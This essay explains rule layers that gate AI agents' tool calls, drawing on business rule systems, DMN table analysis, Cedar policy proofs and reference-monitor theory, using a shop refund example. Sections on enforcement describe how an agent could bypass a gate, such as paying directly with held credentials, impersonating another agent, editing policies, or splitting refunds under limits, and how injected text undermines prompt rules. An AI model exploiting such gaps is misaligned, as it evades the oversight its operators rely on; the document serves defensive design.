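# Declarative rule layers as guardrails for AI agents: the evidence from business rule management systems

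## How a rule layer works and how it is attached to an agent

A business rule management system (BRMS) is software in which an organisation writes, tests, deploys and logs its decision rules separately from the application code that uses them. Banks, insurers and government agencies use these systems for decisions that recur with small variations, such as whether to grant a loan, what premium to charge, or who qualifies for a benefit. The engines inside them have been on sale since the early 1990s.

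An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and acts through other software. A rule layer is a set of rules kept outside the model, together with a program that applies them. Each action the model proposes must pass that program before it runs. Software companies have been putting rule layers around agents since 2025, and AWS, Amazon's cloud company, opened one to all its customers in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance staff set the limits on an agent's tools without changing the agent's code.

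### Why firms took rules out of their programs

Firms had business rules in their software before they bought a BRMS, but often nobody could say exactly what the rules were. *Agile Business Rule Development* (Boyer and Mili, 2011) describes a natural gas supplier whose contracts with public utilities were worth eight or nine figures. Its managers worked out from the yearly results that it ought to be earning more, and that some customers had very good deals without either side knowing it. The contract officers kept the pricing rules in their heads and in separate spreadsheets on their laptops. A US state had a similar problem in its welfare programmes, where caseworkers made inconsistent decisions on eligibility and managers had to ask them which rules they were using.

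Code applies a rule the same way every time, but the people responsible for the rule usually cannot read the code. In another of Boyer and Mili's cases, a lender's representative thought that an applicant's credit score should make up about 80 per cent of a risk score. The developers found 90 per cent in the program, but her own calculations contradicted that figure too, so they went through the Java code with her on a screen. The program applied the 90 per cent weight again each time it added another factor, which cut the credit score's share to 81 per cent after two factors and about 73 after three. She could follow this only because she had programmed in COBOL thirty years earlier. This rule was at least in one place. Boyer and Mili write that the logic is more often spread over input screens, configuration files and database procedures.

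Changing rules was also slow. An insurer's marketing department checked every month, against the previous six months of data, whether groups such as drivers aged 18 and 19 were covering their costs, and recommended new underwriting rules. The IT department then needed at least four months to put a change into the system. By the final round of testing, everyone knew the rules were already three months out of date.

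The Business Rules Group's *Business Rules Manifesto* (2003), from an association of specialists in the field, set out a remedy in ten short articles. Organisations should keep rules separate from the procedures that use them and state them declaratively, as a set of statements whose order doesn't matter. Business people should be able to check the wording. An exception to a rule should be another rule, and the system must always be able to explain how it reached a conclusion. These were aspirations, and a product can be called a BRMS while failing to meet several of them.

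### What a BRMS contains

IBM's Operational Decision Manager (ODM) has the usual parts. Decision Center is the half of the product meant for business staff. IBM's *Overview* of Decision Center describes a rule store and web consoles where business staff write, check and deploy rules with limited help from IT. The programmers' half supplies the vocabulary. Before a manager can use a phrase such as "the age of the customer" in a rule, someone has to connect it to the field in the company's data that holds the age.

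Rules come in several formats, and the decision table is the easiest for an outsider to read. Each row is a rule, and the columns hold the inputs to test and the outcome. According to Red Hat's guide to Decision Manager, rule authors can fill in these tables in a web form or upload them as spreadsheets. A cell can hold a range, where a square bracket includes the end value and a round one excludes it, so [1 .. 100] covers 1 to 100 inclusive.

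A refund policy for an invented online shop can be written as a decision table. The inputs are the refund amount, from 0 to 1,000 dollars, and the days since delivery, from 0 to 90. All combinations of these values make up the rule space, the set of cases that the people who wrote the table declared possible.

| Rule | Amount | Days since delivery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | up to 100 dollars | up to 30 | allow |
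| R2 | over 100 dollars | up to 30 | ask a person |
| R3 | any | over 60 | deny |
| R4 | up to 50 dollars | any | allow |

The "ask a person" in R2 is an old technique. Boyer and Mili mention online insurance quotation systems that accept or decline the clear cases and mark borderline ones for "manual referral" to a human underwriter, who follows a manual with slightly different rules.

The engine applies the table. According to IBM's *Overview* of Decision Server, the programmers' half of ODM, an application sends input values to the engine and gets a decision back. Administrators can keep earlier versions of a set of rules and return to one if a change goes wrong. A store that IBM calls the decision warehouse keeps a trace of past decisions, so an auditor can look up an old transaction and see all the rules that affected it. This trace is the audit log, which in full form records each decision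 with the facts used, the rule that fired and the version of the rules.

Before rules go live, authors can also run them on test scenarios with known right answers or simulate their effect on business measures, as IBM's *Authoring and managing rules* describes. A replay is a simulation that runs new rules on recorded cases to see which decisions would change; vendors call it impact simulation. The insurer's monthly exercise with young drivers was close to a replay done by hand. IBM's *Documentation Index* for ODM 9.6.0 still lists testing, simulation and execution traces, along with a chapter on connecting the system to AI agents.

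### Agents and tool calls

A language model produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, such as a function that searches the order records or one that pays out a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the developer gives the model a list of tools and the form that each one's inputs must take. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own". Other code carries out the operation and passes the result back to the model. The model may then make another call, and the loop continues until it stops making them.

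A rule layer works between an agent's request and the action, while the request is still just data handled by ordinary software. The gate is the part of the rule layer that receives each tool call and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person.

The gate also provides a fixed point for checking an agent's actions. In an ordinary BRMS installation, programmers write the application to request a decision at fixed points, such as when a loan application comes in. An agent otherwise has few such points, because the model picks its own route through the task. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes from this that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted actor and put the check where its output turns into action. AWS's customers write the rules in a language called Cedar.

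### One refund on its way through the gate

A customer tells a shop's agent that a kettle arrived cracked ten days ago and asks for an 80 dollar refund. The model outputs a call to the issue_refund tool with the order number and the amount.

The gate must first intercept the call. AWS does this with a gateway, a server between the agent and its remote tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway checks every request it receives against the stored rules before the tool can run. FORGE, the gate that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), instead hooks into the agent's own software and suspends the call before that software hands it to the tool. Both kinds of gate can stop only the calls that pass through them, and some calls do not. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers,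 and such a call is normally complete before the customer's application is notified of it. The shop's own code runs the refund tool, as is common for tools, so a gate can stop that call.

The call contains a tool name, an order number and a figure, but the table also has a column for days since delivery. A piece of code called the connector supplies the missing value. It reads the figure as dollars, looks up the order in the shop's records, finds the delivery date and counts ten days. This produces two facts, amount 80 and days 10, in the form the rules use. A connector does much the same job as the vocabulary mapping in ODM, and a manager who reads only the table will not see it.

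Some of the facts that rules check are more trustworthy than others. One of AWS's sample rules, on bulk discounts, takes the customer's tier from a signed identity token that the model cannot alter, but takes the order quantity from arguments that the model wrote. Another sample rule refuses any refund more than 90 days after the order date, which is also one of the call's arguments. If the model gets that date wrong, the gate will correctly apply the rule to the wrong date. The shop's connector avoids this problem for the delivery date by taking it from the records. FORGE also collects facts about the session's history, so a rule can refuse an outgoing email if the agent has earlier read both a secret file and a document from an untrusted source.

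Next comes the evaluation. The amount is no more than 100 dollars and the days no more than 30, so R1 matches. R2 needs a larger amount, R3 an older delivery and R4 a smaller amount. R1 is the only match, and its outcome is allow. (The table does have gaps, and rows that conflict, which a program can find before any call comes in.)

The gate releases the call, the payment system sends the money, and the model receives the result and tells the customer. If the kettle had cost 250 dollars, R2 would have matched and the gate would have held the call for a member of staff. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, an open design for gates, provides for five outcomes: a gate can allow a call, deny it, escalate it to an approver, let it through with a warning, or change its content, for instance by blacking out part of a text. When FORGE refuses a call, it sends the agent an explanation, and the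 agent can try something else.

Finally, the gate writes a log entry containing the call, the two facts, R1, the version of the table and the outcome. Products differ in how much of this they record. Microsoft's design leaves tool arguments out of its telemetry by default to protect personal data. Such an entry shows which policy led to which decision, but it lacks the 80 dollars and the ten days, so nobody could use it to check what a new table would have decided.

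### When no rule matches, or a fact is missing

If the agent calls a tool that no row covers, such as one that issues store credit, the gate falls back on a default, which either refuses the call (default deny) or lets it through (default allow). Palumbo and colleagues let whoever installs FORGE choose the default, which applies only when no deny or allow rule matches. A matching deny rule always overrides a matching allow rule. AWS's gateway, once it has a set of rules attached, blocks everything that no rule permits. Default deny will stop legitimate work that nobody thought to write a rule for, while default allow will let through harm that nobody thought of. Wrongly blocking a call seems the less harmful mistake for a tool that moves money, but it may well not be for a tool that looks up a parcel's location.

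The gate may also be unable to finish its evaluation. If the order records are offline, the connector has the amount, 80 dollars, but not the delivery date, so the gate cannot decide R1 or R3. A gate that fails closed refuses the call whenever it meets an error or lacks a fact it needs. Microsoft's specification requires this. Under it, the gate denies a call if the gate itself has an error, or if the call needs an approver and no approval system is available.

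A missing fact can also change a decision without raising an error. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research that treats any fact not on record as false. For example, a rule might refuse a refund if the fraud team has flagged the order. If the flag never reaches the gate, the condition is false and the rule does not fire. If the gate allows calls by default, the refund then goes through without an error. Rule writers can guard against this by making the rule deny a call unless a required fact is on record. One of Palumbo and colleagues' sample rules denies a protected call when there is no approval on record, so a lost record leads to a refusal. Red Hat's rule expressions have a third truth value, null, which separates unknown facts from false ones, but somebody still has to decide what the gate does with a null.

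### Rules in the prompt and rules on request

A much simpler way to give an agent a refund policy is to paste it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Microsoft, in announcing its specification, says such instructions "aren't enforceable". They reach the model in the same stream as the customer's messages, the contents of documents and the results of tools, any of which may contain an attacker's text. Palumbo and colleagues call prompt rules a best-effort measure. A model may follow them nearly every time, but the same model interprets the rule and proposes the action, and nothing checks the action afterwards.

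Prompt rules are still useful when there is a gate. They let the agent avoid calls that the gate would refuse, and they can cover things that no table has a column for, such as asking which item broke. In their customer-service tests, Palumbo and colleagues used both the gate and the written policy in the prompt.

Developers can also write the checks into the code of the agent or each tool. AWS acknowledges that this is more robust than a prompt, but objects that the checks end up scattered across many tools, which makes them hard to audit. Boyer and Mili made the same complaint about loan software in 2011.

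A rule service that the agent may consult cannot block a payment, though it is the arrangement most easily confused with a gate. Viaud (2025), in *ODM 9.5.0.1 integrates with decision assistant and delivers many enhancements*, announced that agents can reach IBM's decision services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. With that connection, the shop's table would be another tool the agent could call. The model could send it 80 dollars and ten days and get back "allow", from the same engine and the same row as before. It could also skip the check, send the wrong number of days, or receive "deny" and call issue_refund anyway.

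An organisation could put the same decision service behind a gate, which would make its answers binding on the agent. Microsoft's design allows this, because a gate built to it can pass the evaluation to an outside program that the owner chooses. The main question about a vendor's rules for agents is therefore whether a call can reach the tool without being checked against them.

### Two questions for the evidence

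For people to inspect and change such a layer safely, the shop's refund manager should be able to read the four rows and predict which refunds will be paid. If she raises the limit in R1 from 100 to 150 dollars, she needs to know beforehand which decisions will change, including any she did not mean to change. When a customer complains in March about a refusal in January, she must be able to find out which rule led to the refusal and which facts it was applied to.

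The default and the fail-closed rule handle some of the cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. A parcel that never arrived has no delivery date, so a gate that fails closed will refuse the refund, which is safe but unhelpful. Other cases are harder to notice. Suppose the shop recalls a 200-dollar heater as a fire hazard, and a customer asks for a refund on day 75. R3 matches, the gate refuses the refund, and the log shows only that the rule was applied as written.

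## What can be proved about a rule set before it runs

The shop's refund table has only four rows, so a patient reader could find its faults by eye, but a large lender's table may have hundreds. A program can check a table that large and prove, without running any test cases, whether some inputs match no rule or match two rules with different outcomes. No method can do this for every ordinary computer program, but a decision table can express much less than a programming language, so its meaning is easy to determine.

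### What a decision table means

*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) defines that meaning for Decision Model and Notation (DMN), an industry standard for such tables. In this definition, every input has a type, such as number or text, and may have a declared range, like the refund table's 0 to 90 days. A rule has one condition for each input and an outcome. Input values trigger the rule if each lies in its declared range and satisfies the rule's condition for that input.

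A table is complete if every combination of values in the rule space triggers at least one rule. If Tₖ(x) means that the input values x trigger rule k, a table with p rules is complete when:

For every x in the rule space: T₁(x) or T₂(x) or … or Tₚ(x)

DMN tables have a label for whether they are complete, and the default is "complete". The label only records what the author intended, so somebody still has to check the formula to establish that the table is complete.

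A table also has a hit policy, which determines what happens when several rules match the same input. The Unique policy forbids such overlaps. The Any policy allows them if the matching rules agree on the outcome. The Priority policy uses the matching rule with the highest priority, and the First policy uses the matching rule nearest the top of the table.

### Rules as boxes

Calvanese and colleagues check these properties by treating the table as a geometric figure. For the refund table, the horizontal axis is the amount in dollars and the vertical axis is the number of days. The rule space is a rectangle 1,000 units wide and 90 high, with an area of 90,000, and each rule is a smaller rectangle inside it. R1, for example, runs from 0 to 100 dollars and from 0 to 30 days. Each additional input adds a dimension, so a third would turn the rectangles into boxes. Text values can be included by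 giving each one its own interval on an axis, such as 0 to 1 for refinancing and 1 to 2 for paying off a credit card.

A rule is missing where no box covers the space, and rules overlap where boxes intersect. The boxes always have sides parallel to the axes, because DMN's simple condition language compares an input only with fixed values. A rule that a refund may not exceed the price paid compares two inputs, so no box can represent it. The connector would have to make that comparison and pass the result to the table as a yes or no.

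To find the gaps, the program sweeps a line along one axis and stops wherever a rule begins or ends. On the amount axis, it stops at 0, 50, 100 and 1,000 dollars. The same rules apply everywhere between two consecutive stops, so the program only has to check how those rules cover the other axis.

- From 0 to 50 dollars, R1, R3 and R4 apply. R4 covers all 90 days, so there is no gap.
- From 50 to 100 dollars, R1 covers the first 30 days and R3 everything after day 60. The days between are uncovered.
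- From 100 to 1,000 dollars, R2 and R3 leave the same days uncovered.

The last two gaps are adjacent and cover the same days, so the program merges them and reports one missing rule, for amounts over 50 dollars between 30 and 60 days. A similar sweep finds the overlaps. With more inputs, the program repeats the procedure on each axis in turn.

| Part of the rule space | Rules that match | Area | Share |
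|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 dollars, over 30 and up to 60 days | none | 28,500 | 31.7% |
| Up to 50 dollars, over 60 days | R3 (deny) and R4 (allow) | 1,500 | 1.7% |
| Up to 50 dollars, up to 30 days | R1 and R4 (both allow) | 1,500 | 1.7% |
| Everything else | exactly one rule | 58,500 | 65.0% |

The gap is worse than it looks in the table of rules, because the gate's default decides a large class of refunds that nobody at the shop considered. A 900-dollar refund needs a person's approval on day 20, but no rule matches it on day 45, so a gate that allows by default would pay it without approval. A gate that denies by default would refuse a 60-dollar refund on day 31.

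The gap covers 31.7 per cent of possible inputs, but its share of actual requests could be very different, and measuring that share requires recorded cases. If most customers ask for small refunds soon after delivery, as is likely, far fewer than a third of requests would fall into the gap.

### Does the method work on large tables?

Calvanese and colleagues tested their algorithms on tables derived from 235,629 loans made through LendingClub, a lending marketplace. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade and turned every path through a tree into a rule, which gave nine tables of about 500, 1,000 or 1,500 rules. The tables had no faults at this point. The researchers then added some by picking a tenth of the rules and widening one cell in each to create overlaps, or narrowing one to create gaps. These are the times for the smallest and largest tables, on one core of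 a laptop processor:

| Inputs | Rules | Time to find gaps | Time to find overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 499 | 0.16 s | 0.30 s |
| 3 | 1,492 | 1.67 s | 24.5 s |
| 5 | 505 | 0.16 s | 0.20 s |
| 5 | 1,506 | 1.94 s | 5.37 s |
| 7 | 502 | 2.17 s | 5.72 s |
| 7 | 1,496 | 18.3 s | 30.7 s |

Half a minute is short enough to run the check whenever somebody saves a change to a table. The experiment doesn't show how many faults real tables have, because the researchers planted the faults themselves.

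The length of the fault list also matters, because a person has to work through it. For the largest table with seven inputs, the program reported 371 sets of overlapping rules. A second program, which the team wrote to reproduce the output of the commercial editor Signavio, reported 62,217 for the same table. When three rules overlap, that method also lists each pair among them, sometimes several times. The team's own editor, demonstrated in *A Tool for the Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016), also marks the overlaps whose outcomes agree, so a reader can leave harmless ones like R1 and R4 until later.

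Commercial modelling tools now include such checks. In an example from Sparx Systems, its tool found a gap in a long table caused by one wrong bracket. A cell contained (580..600], which excludes 580, where the author had meant [580..600]. Few people would notice that by reading. Coverage varies, however. According to Trisotech's *Model Validation*, the company's analysis skips any table whose hit policy is not unique, any or priority.

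### One conflict under four hit policies

A customer asks for a 40-dollar refund on day 75. R3 refuses it because more than 60 days have passed, and R4 allows it because the amount is small. The result depends on the hit policy:

| Hit policy | Decision | Does the check report an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | none defined | yes, and also for R1 and R4 |
| Any | none defined | yes, because the outcomes differ |
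| Priority | deny if R3 ranks higher, allow if R4 does | no |
| First | deny, since R3 is above R4 | no |

For priority tables, Calvanese and colleagues' hit-policy test checks only for masked rules. A rule is masked if a higher-priority rule covers its whole box, so it never decides the outcome. No rule in the refund table is masked, whichever of R3 and R4 ranks higher. The test therefore doesn't detect their conflict under either ranking, even though the two rankings lead to opposite answers for the customer.

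Under the First hit policy, dragging R4 above R3 would also reverse the decision. Red Hat, summarising the DMN standard, notes that first-hit tables are common but not good practice, because they make it hard to see the decision logic as a whole. The Priority policy can also change meaning when a table moves between products, because Calvanese and colleagues rank the rules, whereas Oracle's *About Hit Policies* ranks the outcomes. If the outcomes are ranked in the order deny, ask a person, allow, a deny rule would win wherever it overlaps with another rule.

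Unique is the strictest policy and probably the best for a gate, because it makes the author settle every conflict in advance. The refund manager could satisfy it by limiting R4 to refunds after day 30 and up to day 60, and adding a row R5 that sends larger refunds in the same period to a person. The five boxes would then fill the rectangle without overlapping. This assumes the shop wants to refuse small refunds after day 60, which the program cannot verify.

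### Permit and forbid rules

Languages for access policies handle conflicts differently. In Cedar, the language of AWS's gateway, each policy either permits or forbids something. The word permit or forbid is followed by a scope, which can limit the policy to certain users, actions and resources, and sometimes by conditions, such as a limit on an amount (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does.

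The shop could write R1 and R4 as permits and R3 as a forbid. Cedar would then deny the 40-dollar refund on day 75, because a matching forbid always overrides a permit. It would also deny the 900-dollar refund on day 45, because no policy permits it. The order of the policies makes no difference. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so R2's "ask a person" would need an addition, perhaps a separate action for refunds that a staff member has approved.

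Every request now has a definite answer, but the shop may not have wanted these answers. Cedar refuses requests that fall in the gap and resolves the conflict in favour of R3, without warning about either.

Cutler and colleagues proved the basic guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The guarantees include default deny and the override by forbid policies. The proofs apply to a model of Cedar, but customers run a separate program written in Rust. To check that the two agree, the developers give both the same randomly generated inputs and compare the results. This had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. The testing is strong evidence that the Rust program behaves as the model does, but it is not a proof.

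According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so an error can disable a prohibition that a gate depends on. Suppose the connector cannot find a delivery date and leaves out the number of days. R3, the prohibition, fails when it tries to read the missing value, so Cedar ignores it. R4 checks only the amount and permits the 40-dollar refund. That refund happens to be reasonable if the parcel never arrived, but it is a mistake if the parcel was delivered last year and its record is temporarily unavailable.

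Cedar has a validator that can prevent most such errors. Developers write a schema, which declares the kinds of users, resources and actions and the data each carries. If the schema marks the number of days as optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads it without first checking that it is there. Developers can skip validation, but Cedar also returns a list of the policies that failed, so the shop could set its gate to refuse a refund whenever that list is not empty.

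### What Cedar Analysis can prove

The validator deals with types and missing values. AWS released a separate tool in June 2025 to compare what policies allow. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes how the tool translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Given an old and a new set of policies, the tool reports whether they allow exactly the same requests, whether the new set allows more or fewer, or whether each allows some that the other does not.

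AWS illustrates this with a photo-sharing application. A single policy lets users view their own photos and any PNG or JPEG photo that isn't private. A developer splits it into three simpler policies: owners may view their photos, anyone may view PNG and JPEG files, and nobody may view private files. The tool reports that the new version, which looks equivalent, is less permissive, because the ban on private files now also applies to their owners. After the developer moves the privacy condition into the policy on PNG and JPEG files, the tool proves that the new version is equivalent to the original.

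The tool can also examine a single set of policies. It looks for a permit that another permit already covers, a permit whose conditions can never be true, a permit that a forbid cancels entirely, and kinds of request that the whole set denies. None of these checks would catch the conflict in the refund rules. R3 cancels only part of R4, since small refunds still go through up to day 60, and neither permit covers the other completely. A DMN check under the unique policy would report that overlap.

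The refund manager could still find it, but only if she thought to ask about it directly. She would write a one-line policy that permits every refund of up to 50 dollars, and ask whether the shop's rules allow everything this policy allows. The answer would be no, with a counterexample such as a 40-dollar refund on day 75.

An analyser can have bugs, and wrongly reporting that two rule sets are equivalent could do more damage than no analysis. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) therefore proves in Lean that five of these analyses neither miss a violation nor raise a false alarm: whether a set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows all that another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets allow nothing in common. Writing the proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation of rules into formulas. The proofs assume that the solver is correct.

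Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that the developers of the Cedar language had published. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found possible mistakes, such as redundant policies, in three of the eight applications. Each application had only 2 to 15 policies, so the times may not hold for a company with thousands.

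### Every decision that a change would alter

Few organisations can list everything their rules ought to guarantee. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) addresses this problem with change-impact analysis. Its program, Margrave, compares the old and new versions of a policy and finds every request on which their decisions differ. An administrator who edits a policy to remove confidential data from a public web page can then see what else the edit changed.

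The main example in the Margrave paper is a university's policy on grades. Faculty may assign and view both internal grades and external ones, the official grades for which they take final responsibility. Students may receive external grades. Someone then adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one did not, and four of them involve external grades. An administrator who expected teaching assistants to handle only internal grades could see at once that something was wrong, even without having written a rule barring them from external grades. After the correction, the list contains only requests by teaching assistants that involve internal grades.

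Margrave stores a policy as a decision diagram. Each point tests one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the user is a student, and each path ends in a decision. Margrave merges identical branches, which usually keeps the diagram small. To compare two policies, it combines their diagrams into one, in which each path ends in a pair of decisions, such as "deny before, permit now". The administrator can then ask for every path that ends in a given pair.

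Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of Continue, a program that conferences used to manage paper reviews. With 50 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million billion possible combinations, too many to test one at a time. Margrave took about two seconds to read the policy and two milliseconds to compute the changes between two versions. It is this fast partly because it leaves out complex conditions and most data types. The refund rules compare amounts and days with limits, so they would need the box method or Cedar's solver instead.

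The same kind of analysis shows what happens if the refund manager raises the limit in R1 from 100 to 150 dollars. If she edits only that cell, R1 and R2 both match refunds of more than 100 and up to 150 dollars in the first 30 days. Under the first policy, with R1 on top, the outcome for those refunds changes from "ask a person" to "allow", and no other decision changes. If R2 were above R1, the edit would change no decisions, even though the table would show the new limit of 150 dollars.

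Cedar's analyses prove whether two sets of policies differ and can produce an example of a difference, but Margrave describes all the differences. Replaying the new rules on recorded cases would show how many past refunds they affect, but would miss any combination that no customer has tried yet.

### Proofs cover only the declared inputs

All these proofs depend on what the rule authors declared, including the range of each input. In Calvanese and colleagues' definition, a value outside its declared range triggers no rule. Day 120 is outside the range, so a refund on that day doesn't trigger R3, even though it meets R3's condition of more than 60 days. The five-row version of the table therefore counts as complete even though it has no decision for that refund.

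Torlak's proofs have similar conditions. They cover only requests and data that conform to the schema, and they assume that every user or resource mentioned in the policies or the data has a record. Torlak explains that without this assumption, missing records would break nearly every property worth proving. For an agent, the connector has to supply data that meets these conditions. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents built around Cedar and points out that Cedar Analysis would need a schema that accurately describes the connector's output. The team's released connector files do not amount to such a schema, and the team did not run the analysis. If a connector leaves out a field that matters to the policy, the model does not cover that part of the call.

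An analyser also cannot judge whether the rules are the right ones. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, found that leading language models nearly always write valid Cedar policies, but that these often grant the wrong access. To detect these errors, they needed a separate statement of what each policy should allow, so their verdicts depend on that statement being correct.

A completeness proof does little to reveal a missing fact, as the recalled heater from the previous section shows. The five-row table has no gaps or overlaps, but the heater gets no refund on day 75 because the table has no column for product recalls. Suppose the manager adds one, with the values yes and no. This doubles the rule space, but the five old rows have no condition on recalls, so they apply to both values and the program still finds no gap. If she then adds a row that allows refunds on all recalled goods,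 the program will report that it overlaps the others.

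## What a gate outside the agent can and cannot enforce

A rule set can pass all of these checks and still fail to constrain an agent that can bypass the gate or rewrite the rules. In the early 1970s, security researchers worked out what such a gate needs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any user might write a program to read files above their clearance.

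### Conditions for any enforcement

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the Air Force expert panel's proposal for a "reference monitor", which would sit between users' programs and everything those programs could use, and check each request against a list of what the user was authorised to do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, check every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

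The panel applied these conditions to a commercial Honeywell system. The hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system was acting for a program. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have closed this gap in theory, but it would have added 200,000 to 300,000 instructions to the monitor, far too many to check in full.

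Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder explained why size matters in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A flaw that opens a forbidden path doesn't show up in normal use, because users don't normally try such paths. Someone has to find it by reading the code, so the code must be small enough to read closely. They made a similar argument for default deny. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse people who should get through, and they soon complain, as a shop's customer will if wrongly refused a refund. A faulty prohibition tends to let people through, which may go unnoticed, since a customer who is wrongly paid a refund probably won't report it.

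All three conditions are harder to meet with agents than they look. If the shop's agent can run scripts and has the payment system's password, it can pay a refund without calling issue_refund. Millstone and colleagues therefore keep the credentials for outside systems behind the gate, where the agent cannot use them directly. Their platform also identifies the calling agent to the gate separately from the call's arguments, because an agent that could state its own identity could impersonate one with wider rights. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from FORGE's guarantee any policy that lets an agent modify the policy itself. The program that evaluates the rules may be small, but the connector and everything else that supplies facts to it must also be correct.

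### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a gate that meets all three conditions can enforce if it watches a program one step at a time and can intervene only by halting it. The paper uses "execution" to mean the whole sequence of steps a program takes, which for an agent is one run.

Such a monitor has three limitations. It sees only the present run, so the policy has to judge each run by itself. It cannot see the future, so it must stop a run as soon as the steps so far break the policy, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before taking them. And it has to reach its verdict after a finite number of steps. The policies that fit these limitations are known as safety properties, and they rule out some "bad thing" that nothing can undo afterwards. In symbols, for a policy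 P:

If run σ violates P, then for some number i, every run that begins with the first i steps of σ also violates P.

"No refund after day 60 without approval" is a safety property, because a run that contains such a refund has broken the rule whatever happens next. A gate can never detect a violation of "Every customer who is owed a refund gets one", which is not a safety property, because the agent could still pay on the next step however long it has delayed. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money, and a monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing.

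A gate cannot enforce some safety properties either. A rule that no customer waits more than 48 hours for a decision is a safety property, because a longer wait cannot be undone. But a gate cannot enforce it by halting the agent, because the customer would still be waiting.

Gates for agents usually refuse a single call and let the agent continue instead of halting it. Schneider considered monitors that notify the program of a violation so that it can try another step, and concluded that they cannot enforce any more policies than monitors that halt the program.

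Schneider described the monitors as simple machines with a memory. One of them enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. It starts in a state that allows everything. When the program first reads a file, the machine moves to a second state, which blocks sending. This works only if the machine recognises every way of reading a file and every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. For an agent, the connector has to recognise these reads and sends.

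### Monitors that change what the program does

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes more powerful monitors. These edit automata can halt a program, as Schneider's monitors do, but they can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions that the program did not attempt.

A monitor that can insert actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, the shop's agent might lock an order while changing it and have to release the lock within ten steps. If the agent still holds the lock at the tenth step, the monitor can release it, whereas a monitor that can only halt the agent would leave the order locked.

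Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the policy. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound for nearly any policy. Most of the difficulty in designing a gate comes from making it transparent as well.

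An edit automaton could in theory hold back a series of actions until it had confirmed that the whole series was acceptable, and then release them together. This rarely works for agents, because an agent that looks up an order needs the answer before it can choose its next call, so the gate has to decide on each call as it arrives. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about interactive programs in general, and add that a monitor cannot insert an action if it lacks the data for it, such as a password.

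Several gates for agents edit what passes through them. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE; Millstone and colleagues, August 2026) can narrow a database query before it goes out and remove records or fields from the response before it reaches the model. A support agent can then read an order without the customer's card number, whereas a gate that can only allow or refuse would have to withhold the whole record or release all of it.

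### Why some rules need history

Each row of the refund table depends on facts about a single call. Suppose the shop adds two rules: the agent may pay a refund only after verifying the customer's identity, and no customer may receive more than 500 dollars a day.

The table gives the same result for an 80-dollar refund on day 10 whether or not the agent has checked who is asking. To enforce the first rule, the gate therefore has to record earlier steps, as Schneider's machine does with its two states. To enforce the second, it has to keep a running total. Without a daily limit, an agent could pay out 900 dollars as ten refunds of 90 dollars, because each one would match R1 and go through without a person's approval. With the limit, the gate refuses the sixth refund, which would raise the total from 450 to 540 dollars.

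Both rules are safety properties, as access rules that depend on history generally are (Basin et al., 2012), so a gate with a reliable record of the past can enforce them. The shop could keep its decision table and add two columns, "identity verified" and "refunded today". The table would remain stateless, and the connector would have to keep the history and turn it into facts for the table.

The daily total has to persist after a conversation ends, or a customer could start a new one and get another 500 dollars. The gate also has to handle calls that arrive together. If a customer has received 400 dollars and two conversations each request 90 more, both checks may read the total as 400 and allow the call, which brings the total to 580. Millstone and colleagues require the gate to read one settled version of the history and to decide such calls one at a time. Their production system has cumulative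 limits, but the version they released does not enforce them.

### Three ways to represent the past

The most direct method is to keep a list of everything the agent has done. Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025), does this. The list, called a trace, records each tool call with its arguments and output, along with relevant facts from the tools' data at that moment. Rule authors write conditions on the trace using terms such as "before" and "after". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the end of the trace, translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas, and uses a solver to check whether the trace still satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to generate a different call.

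One of its rules for a shop lets the agent read an order's details only if the agent has already looked up a user by email address, the lookup succeeded, the order exists, and that user owns it. This is much more precise than "verify the customer first", and that precision makes it easier to see what the rule doesn't check. A stranger who knows the customer's email address and order number would satisfy it.

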